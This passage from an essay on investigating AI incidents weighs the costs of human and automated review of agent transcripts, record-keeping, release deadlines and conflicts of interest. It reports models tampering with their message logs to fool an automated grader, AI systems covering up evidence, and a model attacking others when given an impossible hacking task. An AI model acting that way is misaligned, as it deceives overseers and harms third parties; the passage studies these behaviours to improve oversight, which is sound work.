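METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was one of the narrower ones. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned for two more because they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and then for another two because the set of transcripts was incomplete. They published four weeks after they first arrived.

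They took no payment, but estimate that they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. If all three had worked full-time for those four weeks, at an assumed $1,000 a day each, their time would have cost about $60,000. The computing therefore probably cost more than their time, mainly because of the size of the incident.

Having people read the same material would have cost far more. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words and takes roughly 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 of them would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work for one person, and would cost $6.5 million at $100 an hour. On these rough figures, using software cost about a sixteenth as much. An incident of this size would be hard to investigate at all without software.

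But the investigators called their AI assistants "often-unreliable", and a cheaper investigator is not always better. In the $1 million example from the first section, a human investigation cost $20,000, found the cause half the time and wrongly blamed a harmless anomaly 2% of the time. The investigation threshold was about 5.9%. Suppose an automated investigator costs only $2,000 but finds the cause 30% of the time and blames a harmless anomaly 5% of the time. With the same $500,000 cost for acting on a wrong finding, the threshold rises to about 8.3%, because the lower success rate and extra false findings together outweigh the saving.

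Much of that disadvantage would disappear if a person checked each alarming finding before anyone acted on it. If the check eliminated all the false findings and added an average of $500 to each investigation, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. Automated investigators are therefore most useful for deciding what people should read, as they were in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. They are much less suitable for closing a case on their own, particularly if the investigating model resembles the model being investigated.

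Automation may also help find remedies. Anthropic tested whether Claude could develop its own methods for reducing alignment failures, and called the findings encouraging. It also warned that the failures in the experiment were narrower than those in real products, and that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. This limitation matters for new anomalies, because an automated researcher improves what it can score and there is not yet a way to score a new anomaly.

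A good investigation makes later ones easier by turning a surprise into a routine test. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. If another model responds to an impossible task by attacking somebody else, these tests may catch it within hours. Fixing what an investigation finds can take far more work than the investigation itself. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

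### Records that investigators need

Investigators can use only the records that someone kept. The most useful records are often ordinary ones that people throw away because nothing seemed wrong at the time.

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, including the chain of thought | What the agent did and the reasons it gave |
| Network and login records from outside the sandbox | Whether the transcript is accurate and complete |
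| The exact version of the model | Whether the behaviour recurs in a replay |
| The task, tools, permissions and settings | Whether the task was possible and the sandbox closed |
| Every alert, with the reason for any dismissal | Base rates, and links between mild signs |

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face model is a good example of keeping the evidence while containing the risk. It shut down every use of the model and removed all copies except the stored versions, which it moved to restricted storage so that it could study the model later. It had also preserved the contents of the package store in July before rebuilding it. By contrast, OpenAI says its replays of the long-horizon incidents were imperfect partly because it could not reconstruct the original environments exactly.

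Storing transcripts is cheap. Ten million transcripts of a million tokens each would take up about 40 terabytes and cost around $800 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Copies of whole test environments are much larger, so a laboratory could keep them only for flagged runs and a random sample of the others, and keep instructions for rebuilding the rest. Users' conversations contain private information, so a laboratory needs a limit on how long it keeps them and strict rules on access.

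Agents may also try to alter the records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to fool the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence. At a minimum, the agent should not be able to write to the main copy of its record, and someone should regularly compare that copy with an independent one.

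### Deadlines and a company's interest in the answer

A release date can raise the threshold for investigating an anomaly even when the evidence stays the same. In the first section's $50 million example, a $20,000 investigation was worthwhile if the anomaly had more than a 0.08% chance of being a warning sign. If the investigation also delays a release by a week, at a cost of $2 million, the threshold rises to about 8%. An estimated chance of 0.5%, which easily justified the investigation without the delay, would no longer be enough.

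Investigating surprising behaviour often doesn't require delaying a release. Investigators can usually start reading transcripts while the rest of the company prepares the release, and decide about a delay only if they find something. People who assume that every investigation means a delay will resist investigations that would have caused very little disruption. An answer is also most valuable in the last days before a release, when the company can still prevent all of the harm to users. The executives who reportedly told OpenAI employees that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible may have considered only the drawbacks of investigating.

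A company also doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the $50 million, through lost customers or lawsuits, its own threshold is 0.8% instead of 0.08%. It would then drop the anomaly that has a 0.5% probability, although the investigation would be well worth its cost for society as a whole. The company reaches this decision honestly, by calculating correctly from its own losses.

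A developer's interests can also affect its conclusions. It would usually prefer to find a fault in the test than in the model, because a test takes less time to fix. But it could also gain from an alarming finding. Axios notes that Anthropic, in its account of its pauses, repeated the case for slowing down frontier AI development across the industry, a case that frightening incidents strengthen. Neither motive shows that a finding is wrong, but both are reasons to publish enough data for other people to check it.

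OpenAI plans, among other changes, to state more clearly who can pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the changes. It would help if the person who can order a pause were not also responsible for the release date.

Outside investigators reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because they depend on the company for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had this relationship in mind while drafting. OpenAI also limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' chains of thought, to protect its intellectual property, whereas their private report had more than a hundred. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the credits for the Hugging Face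 work would have been less than 1% of that.

Common Dreams reports a proposal by two experts, Arnold and Llerena, for a US federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony about serious AI incidents. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Once an incident was public, such a body could get access without the company's consent. But companies might become more reluctant to write down their doubts if any record of an oddity could later be used as evidence against them. Legal protection for companies that promptly record and report mild anomalies would reduce that risk. The body could also ask for a random sample of the alerts a company had dismissed, which would test the company's threshold for investigating better than the incidents it had already decided were serious.
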